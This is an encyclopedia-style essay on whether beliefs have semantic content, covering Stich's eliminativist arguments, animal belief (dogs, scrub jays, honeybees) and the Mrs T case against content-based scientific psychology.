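# Belief states without semantic content, and the eliminativist case against attributing contentful beliefs to minds and machines

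## What it means for a belief to have content

A belief is the attitude a person has toward whatever she takes to be true, such as that it is raining or that Jakarta is in Indonesia. In daily life people tell beliefs apart with a "that"-clause, and the belief's content is what the clause expresses. Since the middle of the twentieth century, a number of philosophers have doubted whether content belongs in a serious account of the mind. Some of them think psychologists should classify inner states without mentioning content. Others go further and hold that nothing inside a head or a machine has any content.

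In an example from Eric Mandelbaum and Cristina Ballarini's 2025 entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the refrigerator because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside. Explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and similar states is an everyday practice that philosophers call folk psychology. Anyone who explains Sydney's walk this way assumes that her belief has both a causal role and a content, and much of the debate depends on distinguishing the two.

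### Role and content

The causal role of a state is the pattern of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. Seeing the bottles, or hearing from a flatmate that he has been shopping, would tend to give Sydney her belief. Eric Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans*, lists some effects of believing that there is beer in the fridge. The believer goes to the fridge if she wants a beer, says yes if asked whether there is any, and is surprised if she opens the door and finds none. All of this holds only other things being equal, since Sydney may be too tired to get up or may want to keep the beer for herself.

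Many philosophers think that playing such a role is what makes a state a belief, a view called functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares such a state to a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, so long as it does the right job in the computer. Functionalists differ about how much of the world to count as part of the role. In *The Theory-Theory*, a chapter of his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stephen Stich (1983) describes a narrow version, which counts only a state's actual and possible links to sensory stimulation, other inner states and bodily movement. On this version, Stich's dog Fido shares his toothache if some state of Fido's has the same pattern of potential causes and effects, whatever Fido's history and surroundings, and even if Fido is a robot with a silicon brain.

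Sydney's belief that there is beer in the refrigerator has a truth condition: it is true if there is beer there and false if there is none. Her desire for a beer is neither true nor false, even if the refrigerator is empty. It has a satisfaction condition instead, which is met if she gets a beer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes this contrast in terms of direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to come to match a desire.

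Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which means they are states directed at a proposition, the kind of thing a "that"-clause can express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can believe the same thing. The attitude and the proposition can vary independently. Sydney believes that there is beer in the refrigerator, for example, while her flatmate might only hope so. A belief must also have the same truth value as the sentence that expresses its content. Maggie's belief that there are no pandas in Tibet is true exactly when "There are no pandas in Tibet" is true. It therefore makes no sense to say that John's belief is true but what he believes is false.

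Folk psychology uses the contents of beliefs and desires to predict behavior. One of its rules of thumb is that if someone wants X and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, she will tend to do Y. "X" and "Y" are placeholders for contents, and the same content has to appear in both the desire and the belief. That is how we know that a desire for beer will combine with a belief about the refrigerator and not with a belief about pandas. A psychology without content needs another basis for this matching, presumably the causal links themselves.

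Some philosophers think a belief's causal role settles its content. Others, including Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, have argued that filling a causal role seems to differ from representing how the world is. What a state represents may depend on what evolution or learning shaped it to track, and two states with the same present causal role might differ in that history.

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel rejects the two-part picture, on which a person believes something when the right kind of representational content plays the right kind of causal role in her cognition. On his view, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is just to have the relevant dispositions to act, feel and think, and no inner item needs to carry the content. The encyclopedia entry on belief supports the intuition with the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps off a spacecraft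 and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if we know almost nothing about the inside of his head. A dispositionalist gives up the assumption that some particular thing inside Rudolfo represents field goals, but still holds that his belief has content and is true or false.

### Reference, ways of thinking and syntax

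The phrase "what a belief is about" is ambiguous. It can mean the thing the belief refers to or the way the believer thinks of that thing. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong and would deny that Clark Kent is. The two names have the same reference, because Superman is Clark Kent, but Lois thinks of him in two ways, and her behaviour depends on which way she is thinking of him. In an emergency she will call for Superman and tell Clark to stand back.

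Philosophers dispute whether the way a believer thinks of something is part of the belief's content. On Russellian views, a name contributes only its bearer to the meaning of a sentence, so "Lois believes Superman is strong" and "Lois believes Clark Kent is strong" cannot differ in truth. Most people find that hard to accept at first, but everyday belief reports often don't reflect how the believer thinks of someone. For example, a small boy, Davy, finds his new teacher too strict, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican, but his mother has correctly reported whom his thought is about, using her own description.

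Content also differs from syntax. A formula's syntax is which symbols it contains and in what order. For example, the formula *Rab* is a relation symbol followed by two names. Its syntax distinguishes it from *Rba*, but it means nothing until someone interprets it. If *R* stands for "is north of", *a* for Oslo and *b* for Rome, the formula is true. If *R* stands for "is heavier than", *a* for the Moon and *b* for the Earth, the same formula is false.

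A machine can work with such formulas without any interpretation. To apply the rule "from *Rab* and *Rbc*, write *Rac*", it only has to detect shapes. On both readings above, the rule leads from truths to truths. If *R* means "is the mother of", the rule leads from truths to falsehoods, but the machine runs in exactly the same way.

In his next chapter, *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich applies a similar thought to brains. His target is the hypothesis, which he associates above all with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that believing something consists in having a sentence suitably stored in the head. Stich imagines that everyone has a tiny screen in the skull, and that the English-looking sentences on it play the causal role of beliefs. Otto's screen shows "It's raining" whenever snow starts to fall around him, and he opens his umbrella only when it shows "It's snowing". The screen also shows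 "Rain is white", and to express what "It's raining" stands for, he says "Es schneit", which is German for "it's snowing". Despite the wording on the screen, Otto clearly believes that it is snowing.

Shape alone does not fix an inscription's content. Giving Otto a private code in which "rain" stands for snow does not help, Stich argues, because such codes are too easy to devise. If any mapping is allowed, the same inscription could just as well stand for sleet or for the dark of night, and every brain state would count as every sentence. The story does not show that causal role fails to fix content, however, because Otto's inscription also differs from other people's in what weather causes it and what actions follow.

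These distinctions matter because a science of the mind has to individuate its states, meaning it needs a rule for when two states count as the same kind. Murat Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, sets out the rules Stich considers for inner sentences. Two inner sentences might count as the same kind because they share a narrow causal role, a content, or something like a shape. Stich quickly dismisses shape. His case against folk psychology rests on the claim that classifying people's states by causal role gives different results from classifying them by content.

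### Three meanings of "content-free"

A philosopher who proposes to describe a mind without content may have any of three quite different ideas in view.

A state has *unsayable content* if no sentence of ours correctly reports what it represents. The usual example is a dog barking up a tree into which a squirrel has run. We may doubt the report "The dog believes that the squirrel is in the tree" because the dog may not have our concept of a tree, as a thing with roots that needs water. Stich has also argued from a similar example. Several philosophers have replied that a dog's grasp of trees may be rich in its own way, full of scents and territorial marks that people ignore, so that our words fit its belief only approximately. Even if our words did not fit at all, it would not follow that the dog's state has no truth condition, since the missing words are a limitation of the people making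 the report. English speakers in 1700 had no sentence to report a modern chemist's belief that boron is an element, but that belief is still true.

*Content-blind classification* sorts states without regard to any content they may have. The syntactic theory of mind, which Stich proposed for psychology, is a developed version of this approach. Classifying states this way does not show that they lack content.

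*Content Essentialism* (Marian David, 2002) raises a stronger possibility. Suppose that believing that snow is white consists in standing in some special relation to an inner sentence, "Snow is white", which means that snow is white. Sentences do not have their meanings essentially, and this one could have meant that flies are mammals, so a person could be in the same inner state while the state had a different content. David has in mind particular, dated states. The general type of state, *believing that snow is white*, could not lose its content, because the content is part of what defines the type. Even for particular states the claim is controversial, and Tyler Burge assumes the opposite. The librarian's point holds either way, because people can ignore a feature when they sort things even if the things could not have lacked it.

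*Absence of content* is far more drastic. A state without content has no truth conditions or satisfaction conditions, so nothing about the world could make it true or false. It might still have the causal role of a belief. The term "belief-like state" covers any state with that role, whether or not it has content. If inner states in general had no content, scientists would have to classify them without reference to content. But our limited vocabulary and the usefulness of classifying states by their causes give no reason to think that the states have no truth conditions. That conclusion needs a separate argument about what content is and whether anything in nature could supply it.

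### What there is to eliminate

Eliminativism about content is the view that inner states have no semantic content. Eliminativism about belief is the view that there are no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* names W. V. O. Quine as an early sceptic about content, and Alexander Rosenberg, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin as more recent philosophers who deny content at least to inner neural states. Whether denying content implies denying belief depends on whether a state must have content to be a belief. Stich (1986), in *Leaving belief behind*, holds that the word "belief" gets its ordinary meaning from its place in commonsense psychology, where beliefs are propositional attitudes. If he is right, a state with the causal role of a belief but no content may not count as a belief.

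The usual route to eliminativism about belief treats folk psychology as a theory. David Lewis's detective story shows how this could threaten beliefs. A detective tells his listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that X once worked with the victim in the gold fields, and so on. The listeners learn who X is supposed to be only from X's role in the story. If nobody did anything like this, "X" refers to no one. On this account, "belief" gets its meaning from folk psychology in the same way, so if folk psychology is badly false, there are no beliefs. Small errors don't matter, because "X" still refers to the culprit even if the detective is wrong about which room X was in. An eliminativist therefore has to show that folk psychology is wrong about something central, and content is an obvious candidate.

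When scientists replace a theory, they sometimes keep the things it described and sometimes conclude that those things never existed. Physicists changed their theory of light almost beyond recognition but never concluded that there was no light, since light turned out to be electromagnetic radiation. Physicians concluded that there are no demons because nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome corresponds to one. Eliminativists about belief expect science to conclude that beliefs, like demons, do not exist.

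Advising science to drop a category is milder than either form of eliminativism. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category, which depends on what gardeners dislike and lumps together unrelated plants. Someone could likewise hold that science has no use for the category of belief while accepting that people have beliefs. This advice is easily confused with the denial that beliefs exist. The encyclopedia's entry on belief lists Stich's 1983 book among works that deny the existence of beliefs, while its entry on eliminative materialism counts the book as a proposal for a better scientific classification, and so as not truly eliminativist. The second reading fits his central proposal better, because an argument that content makes for bad scientific categories leaves open whether beliefs exist.

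The idea that mental terms might apply to nothing dates back at least to C. D. Broad's 1925 book *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, which quickly rejected it. Eliminativism developed mainly from work in the 1950s and 1960s. Wilfrid Sellars suggested in 1956 that our conception of the mind is an inherited theory, though he thought the theory correct. In the 1960s Quine, Paul Feyerabend and Richard Rorty considered replacing mental vocabulary with talk about the body and brain, but they did not always make clear whether this meant that mental states were unreal or were brain states under another name. Paul and Patricia Churchland and Stich gave the debate its modern form in the 1980s.

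The outcome affects whether we can correctly explain what people do by citing their beliefs and desires. Stich's *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* uses "belief-desire thesis" for the expectation that the psychology which finally explains human behaviour will make substantive use of belief and desire, an expectation Stich finds in thinkers as different as Hume and Freud. If eliminativism about belief is true, then "literally speaking, no one believes anything", as the encyclopedia entry on belief puts it, and it is false that Sydney went to the refrigerator because she believed there was beer in it. Talk of belief might still be useful, as talk of the sun going down is.

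For people, most readers will regard that conclusion as a reason to reject the premises. Intuition gives less guidance about animals and machines. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini, much of the older literature allowed thermostats and chess computers beliefs only in a borrowed sense, unless one took a strongly dispositional view of belief, and large language models now make that assumption harder to maintain. Suppose someone says a chess program moved because it wanted to protect its queen and believed that a bishop threatened the queen. If the program has states with those contents and the right roles, the explanation can be literally true. If its states have the roles but not the contents, one could literally say only that a belief-like state and a desire-like state caused the move, without mentioning the queen in describing either state.

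## Animals whose beliefs we cannot put into words

Dogs seem to have beliefs, but it is hard to say exactly what they believe. Stich (1979) turned these two observations into a dilemma in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, four years before he proposed a psychology without content.

### Fido and the bone

The case for animal beliefs starts from the pattern of folk psychology. An animal that has gone without food comes to want food, and usually wants it more as time passes. If it believes there is a meaty bone in the next room, it will tend to want to go there, unless it also believes it will get a bad shock on the way in. Beliefs come from perception and inference. Fido, the dog in Stich's example, might believe that his master will open the door if he scratches at it, and that he can reach a bone once the door is open. From these beliefs he may infer that scratching will get him the bone.

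Some rival theory might explain all this without beliefs and desires. But dogs and people are so close in evolution and behaviour that Stich would find it remarkable if such a theory worked for dogs but could not be adapted to people. Anyone who thinks people have beliefs should therefore think dogs do too.

The case against attributing contentful beliefs to animals begins with a dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard and then paws at the spot. The obvious explanation is that he believes there is a meaty bone buried in the yard, but he may not have the concept of a bone. He doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body, and the bones of the middle ear would not interest him. A plastic bone coated in flavoured soy protein would fool him, and nobody could explain to him what was wrong with it. We would not credit a person that ignorant with beliefs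 about bones. The same problem arises for meat, yards and burying, so no "that"-clause we try seems to state what Fido believes. If we can't say what he believes, we can hardly use his beliefs to explain why he digs.

### Armstrong's way out

The philosopher David Armstrong had tried to solve this problem in his 1973 book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* by using the difference between opaque and transparent reports. An opaque report gives the believer's own way of thinking of something. A transparent report only identifies what the belief is about, as Davy's mother did when she called his teacher Mexican.

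Armstrong proposed that our reports about animals are transparent. When we say that a dog believes his master is at the door, we mean that the dog has a belief of the form *R(a, b)*. Here *a* is a canine concept that picks out the man we call his master, *b* is a canine concept that picks out the door, and *R* is a canine concept that applies to much the same pairs of things as our word "at". On this view, the belief has an exact content that we don't know yet. Armstrong thought that animal psychologists might need generations to find it.

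Stich's first reply is that English has no construction of this kind. Transparent reports let us exchange one name for another name of the same thing, but not one predicate for another that is true of the same things. Suppose the people who are going to audit Jones's class are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class. It doesn't follow, on any reading of that sentence, that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Armstrong needs to exchange predicates, because the dog's concept replaces our predicate "at" as well as our names.

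Stich admits that this problem is superficial, since Armstrong could invent the missing idiom. Fido would believe, in the new sense, that *R(a, b)* if and only if he believes, in the strict opaque sense, that *R′(a′, b′)*, where *a′* and *b′* refer to the same things as *a* and *b*, and *R′* applies to the same, or nearly the same, pairs as *R*. But this definition assumes that some strict report of Fido's belief is true, even if nobody has found it.

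Stich's second reply attacks that assumption. He imagines that, after years of research, psychologists know exactly what triggers Fido's bone-recognising behaviour. An object triggers it if and only if it has the properties *P₁*, *P₂*, …, *Pₙ*, each a complicated specification of shape, chemistry or texture. They put such an object in front of Fido, and he tenses with anticipation. We have already rejected the answer that he believes there is a bone in front of him. It is even less plausible that he believes there is an object with *P₁*, *P₂*, …, *Pₙ* in front of him, because only someone who knew a good deal of geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. So the psychologists know precisely which things fall under Fido's concept but still have no sentence that states his belief.

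Stich traces the difficulty to how people assign content. We are comfortable saying what someone believes only if we can assume she has a broad network of related beliefs that largely matches our own. Research on Fido can't give him such a network. Stich later made a similar point about a person, Mrs T, who lost most of the beliefs related to one she could still recite as her memory failed.

Donald Davidson had already argued that a belief gets its subject matter from the beliefs around it. He asked whether some ancients really believed that the earth was flat. Our earth is a large, cool body circling a hot star, and if they believed none of this, it is less clear that they were thinking about the earth at all. Davidson required the surrounding beliefs to be largely true, whereas Stich requires them to be largely shared with the person reporting the belief. The two tests give nearly the same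 results if most of our own beliefs are true. But a scientist of the distant future whose beliefs were mostly true and mostly unlike ours would pass Davidson's test and fail Stich's.

Davidson's main argument about animals, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, is that a creature cannot have beliefs without the concept of belief, and cannot have that concept without language. Most readers take him to deny that animals think, but Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads him as arguing only that we could never confirm that they do.

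### Must a belief have sayable content?

Stich thinks our ordinary notion of belief combines two features, a certain causal role and a content that we can express. The beliefs of the people around us have both, so we rarely notice that a state could have the first without the second. Stich thinks this can happen in creatures whose beliefs are organised very differently from ours, and he explicitly includes artificial ones. A robot could have states that interact with perception, desire and one another just as beliefs do, even if we could find no sentence to express any of them. Stich thinks the dispute about animals depends on whether such states are beliefs. He works out the consequences of both answers and does not conclude that Fido has no beliefs.

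If animals have beliefs that we cannot put into words, then some beliefs have no obvious truth value. We normally work out a belief's truth condition from the sentence that expresses its content, and we have no such sentence for a dog's beliefs. It is also harder to apply the notion of rationality to these states. Being rational is largely a matter of drawing inferences that generally lead from truths to truths, which makes no sense for states that are neither true nor false.

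If states that we cannot put into words are not beliefs, then animals have no beliefs, and some humans of the remote past or future may have none either. Even for ordinary people, whether a state was a belief would depend on how closely the subject's other states resembled those of the person describing her. The category of belief would then be as little use to psychologists as the category of weeds is to botanists, because this resemblance explains nothing about the subject's behaviour.

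Stich concludes that the question of whether animals have beliefs has no answer. He paraphrases his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Our everyday concept of belief doesn't settle which features are necessary and which are merely usual. Content is one of the more central features, and beliefs without it are odd. Yet he thinks content would be among the first features scientists would drop if they refined the concept for their own purposes.

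### From "we cannot say it" to "it has none"

When we can't express a belief's content, Stich concludes that the belief has no content, and so no truth value. A modern chemist's belief about boron is a counterexample, since it is true even though English speakers in 1700 could not have reported it.

Stich's own future scientist is another counterexample. He uses her to argue that it would be perverse to deny someone beliefs just because her theory is too unfamiliar for us to report. But her students can report it, and whether her belief has a truth value can't depend on who is trying to report it. Hutto (2013), in *Why Believe in Contentless Beliefs?*, holds that the most basic beliefs of animals and people have no content, but our inability to put a belief into words isn't enough to establish that conclusion.

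Even in Fido's case, the psychologists could give something like a truth condition by saying that his state is correct when the object in front of him has *P₁* to *Pₙ*. This would not imply that he thinks in those terms. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a Toronto dissertation, recommends theories on which content need not be linguistic. One is Robert Stalnaker's, which treats a content as a set of ways the world could be. On that approach, we describe Fido's belief by sorting possible situations into those in which he would be right and those in which he would be wrong, using any vocabulary we like.

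When Fido pounces on the plastic bone, he may have mistaken it for a real one, or he may have believed, correctly, only that something chewy with a certain smell was there. The list of properties that trigger his response can't settle which, since the fake has all of them. Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*, gives a version of Stich and Davidson's objection that brings out this problem, and says that nobody has ever rebutted it. According to the objection, ascribing beliefs to animals is empty unless something counts as an animal's believing one specific content rather than another, and without language nothing does. This version is more threatening than the point about missing words because, if it is right, there is no fact for the words to report.

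Glock accepts the first premise but rejects the second. He thinks we can work out an animal's way of thinking from its needs and capacities, and narrow down the content of its beliefs by ruling out candidates. Fido has no use for anatomy, for example, so we can rule out any candidate that mentions skeletons. Some uncertainty will remain, but Glock does not think it prevents us from attributing beliefs.

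### Asking more of dogs than of people

Human belief reports are less exact than the argument assumes. Newen and Starzak (2022), in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, object that the argument over-intellectualises these reports and so sets too high a standard for animals. If a belief's content depends on the whole network around it, no two people believe quite the same thing, yet we readily explain the actions of people who lived two thousand years ago. Some philosophers take this consequence to refute Davidson's kind of holism. The 
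objection has less force against Stich, who requires only a network that largely matches ours. But matching comes in degrees, and he does not say how close a match must be for a report to be good enough.

Newen and Starzak describe a three-year-old who believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow and starts painting him a picture, though she can't define "uncle". When we say she believes this, we allow for what three-year-olds generally understand, and the belief still explains the painting. Newen and Starzak think we should interpret statements about what dogs believe in the same way, relative to what dogs can do and learn. They add, quoting the philosopher Jacob Beck, that people distort even their own non-verbal thoughts when they put them into words.

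This is a good answer to the claim that we can't explain Fido's digging by his beliefs, because a rough report of those beliefs can still explain it. It is weaker against Stich's worry about science, because reports that are only roughly right, and whose roughness depends on who is speaking, seem unsuited to psychological laws.

Newen and Starzak also hold that we can say an animal has beliefs before we know what it believes. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, and anyone who knows that an ant has smelled the acid can predict what it will do. Knowing one of an animal's beliefs isn't enough to predict its behavior in this way, because the same belief can lead to different actions. If Harry believes the sun is shining, he may go to the beach because he wants a tan or stay at home because he fears skin cancer. So we can look for flexible use of information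 first and ask about its content afterwards.

They propose three criteria for belief:

- The animal has informational states that are sufficiently separate from its motives, and that can combine with various motives and with other information.
- These states have some internal structure, typically with parts that represent objects, properties or substances.
- The animal is sensitive to new information, can group it with what it already has on the same subject, and adjusts its states in the light of new evidence.

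Separateness and combinability come in degrees, so states can be more or less belief-like.

### Scrub jays and rotten worms

Their examples include scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. In a 1998 experiment, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide peanuts in one side of a sand-filled tray and wax worms, which the birds prefer, in the other. The two hiding sessions were 120 hours apart, and the birds got the tray back four hours after the second, so the worms had been in the sand for either 4 or 124 hours. One group of jays had learned beforehand that worms rot over the longer period. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand so that the birds could not see or smell where the food had been.

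After 4 hours, 80 per cent of these jays looked first on the worm side. After 124 hours, all of them looked first on the peanut side. For another group, the experimenters had always secretly replaced the old worms with fresh ones, and every bird looked first on the worm side after both delays. So the jays that switched had not simply forgotten the worms sooner than the peanuts. The timing matters because, as *Episodic memory in animals?* points out, an animal can learn where to find a kind of food by simple association.

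A recent replication, *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025), gives only weak support. It added two trays in which the birds had never hidden anything. A jay that had merely lost track of its worms should search those as readily as the tray with the nuts. Only four of the eleven birds completed both tests. All four went first to the worm tray after 4 hours, but only one went first to the pine nuts after 76 hours. Over the whole session, the nut tray got the most searches after the long delay. The shift between delays was not statistically significant for searches overall, but it was for precise pokes of the beak, as opposed to broad sweeps. The case for episodic-like memory in jays still rests mainly on the 1998 experiment and its follow-ups.

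In *What it means when animals have beliefs* (Ruhr-Universität Bochum), Starzak says the best explanation of the jays' switch from worms to peanuts is that they believe the worms have spoiled and have beliefs about where the other food is. The experiment rules out some simpler explanations. A state that registered only "food here" would not send a jay to the worms on one day and to the peanuts on another.

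Someone who wanted to avoid content could redescribe the result. Hiding worms on the left put the jay into one state, finding rotten worms put it into another, and after enough time the two states together caused it to probe on the right. The behaviour is evidence that the jay's states have a flexible causal role. To conclude that they have content, we also need the premise that states with this role carry information that can be right or wrong. Newen and Starzak build that premise into their first criterion.

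### Honeybees

The philosopher Peter Carruthers claims that even honeybees have beliefs and desires with structured contents. He means that these states really exist inside the bee and that their effects depend on how their parts are combined. He also denies that we must be able to express a creature's thought in a "that"-clause for it to count as a thought. Einstein may have had thoughts too sophisticated for anyone else to think, and they would still have been real thoughts.

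A foraging bee that has found nectar dances in the hive. The angle of her dance from the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. A bee that has learned from a dance that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive can use this information both to fly from the hive to the nectar and to fly 200 metres south from the nectar when she wants to get home. Carruthers finds it wildly implausible that bees instead have a separate fixed routine for each task, because at least five routines would have to repeat much the same calculations of distance and direction.

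The phrase "200 metres north" is ours, and no bee has the concept of a metre. Yet an observer can say quite precisely where the nectar must be for the bee's information to be correct. If the bee has a belief here, we can state its truth condition much more easily than we can describe her way of thinking.

Critics object that bees can't combine their supposed concepts freely enough. Gareth Evans held that a creature that can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. A bee scouting for a new home probably never represents where one possible nest site lies in relation to another. Carruthers answers that the bee may have no use for such a thought. In *Invertebrate Minds* he adds that people can recombine their ideas so freely because they can suppose things and reason from what they suppose, as children do in pretend play. He does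 not think a creature needs this freedom in order to think. Calvo Garzón, in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, argues that Carruthers's standard is too easy to meet, because plants would also count as having minds.

*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract, accepts that there may be no sharp line between animals that have beliefs and animals that don't. It proposes that an animal with beliefs must have some representations with a language-like structure, and must form, store and update them much as people do. One test of the second condition is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to revise their attitudes to fit their choices. Researchers have observed related effects, such as valuing a reward more after working hard for it, in several other species. The conference abstract cites only tentative evidence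 of abstract representation in bees.

These criteria take human belief as the standard, but they avoid Stich's objection, which was to science relying on how closely the content of a creature's beliefs resembles ours. A dog could share none of our opinions about bones and still store and revise information by the same principles as we do, and a science of behaviour could use those principles.

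## Two arguments for keeping content out of scientific psychology

Stich thought we have trouble reporting a dog's beliefs because dogs are so unlike us. He later argued that reports of people's beliefs also depend on how much those people resemble us, and that this makes content unfit for scientific use. He had already published an unrelated argument for the same conclusion, involving exact duplicates of people. Both arguments support classifying mental states without reference to their content.

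### Mrs T and McKinley

When Stich was a child, his family employed a woman he calls Mrs T. She had followed politics closely in her youth, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her. In her sixties she still talked about the assassination and how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail. She first forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting, and later forgot what a president does and who George Washington was.

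*Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of Stich's 1983 book, describes a conversation with Mrs T in the last weeks of her life. She could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is. She couldn't say whether she had died herself. Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly all said no.

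Stich supposes, for simplicity, that the illness only erased memories. The state behind Mrs T's words then has the same narrow causal role as before, because that role includes what the state would do in other circumstances. If her other beliefs came back, the state would combine with them as it used to, and she would conclude that McKinley is dead. So our description of what she believes has changed without any change in the state's causal role.

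States with the same narrow causal role can also differ in content because they refer to different things. Tom, a young American with no interest in politics, has picked up a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower, whom he knows only as "Ike". Dick, a young man in Victorian England, has picked up the same few facts about Reginald Angell-James, a public figure of his day also nicknamed "Ike". Both say that Ike was some kind of politician who played golf a lot. The underlying states have the same narrow causal role, but most people think that Tom and Dick believe different things, since their beliefs are about different men. One of the people Stich asked, a well-known psychologist, disagreed.

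In other cases the causal roles differ and we ignore the difference. Suppose someone tells a colour-blind man and a woman with normal colour vision that there is a figure 8 on a sheet of paper in the next room. We would normally say that they believe the same thing. Yet if the sheet is a test for colour blindness, only she could have formed the belief by looking at it.

### Belief reports as comparisons with ourselves

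In the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich tries to explain all these reactions with one hypothesis. When a friend of Andrea's says that Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury, he utters the words "lead floats on mercury" without asserting them, as an actor might. According to Stich, the friend is saying that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead him to say those words sincerely. Stich borrows the idea of this performance from Davidson's account of how we report what people say, and considers the result close in spirit to a view Quine once held.

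Two people's states can be similar in three main ways:

- **Causal pattern.** The states have similar narrow causal roles.
- **Surrounding beliefs.** The states belong to similar networks of belief. Stich calls this "ideological" similarity.
- **Reference.** The words the two people would use to express the states refer to the same things. This can depend on where each person's words came from and how other people in the community use them.

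Mrs T's state differs from ours in its surrounding beliefs, Tom's differs from Dick's in reference, and the colour-blind man's differs from the woman's in causal pattern. How much each difference matters depends on the conversation. Similarly, the Soviet Union is more like Canada than Cuba in a discussion of climate, but more like Cuba in a discussion of political systems.

Stich shows the effect of context by adding a scene to Mrs T's story. She sees her husband strapped into a chair, apparently receiving painful electric shocks. Experimenters tell her that she can stop the shocks by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated, or the green one if he was not. When she rushes to the red button, it is hard to resist saying that she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated. Her condition is the same as in the earlier conversation, which drew attention to everything she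 had forgotten, but this scene draws attention to the part her mental state plays in her reasoning.

Belief reports can still be precise on this view. A gallery visitor who calls two portraits "very similar" may mean it loosely, while an expert who says it about a painting and a forgery is applying a strict standard. In the same way, a report about someone whose language and opinions are close to our own can depend on the exact words she would accept.

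Stich's argument against using content in science can be set out as follows:

1. To attribute a content to someone's state is to say that the state is similar, in the respects that matter in the conversation, to a state the speaker might be in.
2. So whether a state counts as having that content depends partly on who is describing it and why.
3. The laws of a scientific psychology should sort states in a way that does not depend on who is describing them or why.
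4. So the laws of a scientific psychology should not sort states by content.

He supports the demand for observer-independent laws by considering what psychologists would otherwise miss. Take the law that anyone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will tend to come to believe that *q*. A psychologist can apply it only to people to whom she can attribute the belief that *p*. If a young child says that E = mc², a quiz-show producer choosing questions for her will say that she knows it, but someone who needs her to solve a physics problem will say that she doesn't. Similar doubts arise about people with brain damage, such as Mrs T, and about people from very different cultures. Stich discusses people who are said to believe that a cucumber is an ox. We are inclined to report their belief in those words, but also to say that no English sentence could really capture it.

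All these people's states might interact with one another just as ours do. A law that sorted the states by causal role would then cover them all, while one that sorted them by content would leave some out, or would apply in one conversation but not in the next. Aydede describes Stich's objection as a charge that content-based psychology is parochial.

### Beliefs and reports of beliefs

Stich's evidence that belief reports are judgements of similarity consists mostly of people's reactions to stories. He also cites research showing that people are quicker to judge that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, which suggests that they classify things by comparing them with typical examples rather than by using definitions. He admits that this research has no direct bearing on belief reports. In *Replies to Critics*, he says that he has become increasingly sceptical of his old method of consulting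 his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students. A growing body of research suggests that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's.

Even if Stich is right about everyday reports, his conclusion about science may not follow. Fodor and the philosopher Michael Devitt accuse him of confusing beliefs with our reports of them, and Aydede agrees that this is a major mistake. An onlooker would naturally describe Mrs T differently in the two stories, but it doesn't follow that the content of her state differs. People's use of the word "hot" also depends on who is speaking and whether they mean bathwater or the weather, yet physicists found a definite property, temperature, that such remarks roughly track.

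Stich answers this by denying that folk psychology has any notion of content as something beliefs have. On his view, to ascribe content to a belief is just to describe it in a certain way. If so, critics can't appeal to a real content that our reports capture well or badly. But a study of how people talk about beliefs can't show that scientists have nothing more to discover, any more than a study of the word "hot" could have shown that temperature doesn't exist. So the charge succeeds against Stich's argument as it stands, though his critics still have to say what gives a state its content if our reports do not.

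Research on vision may already use a suitable notion of content. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that computational models of perception assign content to an inner state according to the feature of the surroundings it tracks. Stich points out that Mrs T's memory loss would have had little or no effect on what her visual states tracked. Someone modelling her vision would therefore describe those states the same way before and after she became ill. If this notion of content differs from the everyday one, as Stich thinks it does, his argument doesn't apply to it.

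More significantly, Stich concedes that several flourishing branches of psychology seem to use the everyday notions of belief and content. When he wrote the 1983 book, he assumed that all serious psychology would gradually turn into computational theory, but that hasn't happened. Social psychologists have discovered surprising facts about how people form beliefs and preferences. Others study how children come to understand mental states, and why children with autism have difficulty doing so. Closer study might show that these researchers use some other notion of content, but Stich thinks this is unlikely. He finds their success puzzling if everyday content is as vague and observer-dependent as he argued.

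This is strong evidence against the claim that a good science can't use everyday content. It is especially strong because these psychologists study young children and people with cognitive disorders, two of the groups Stich expected content-based psychology to handle badly. They may not have found every generalisation about such people, but they have found some despite the vagueness of everyday content.

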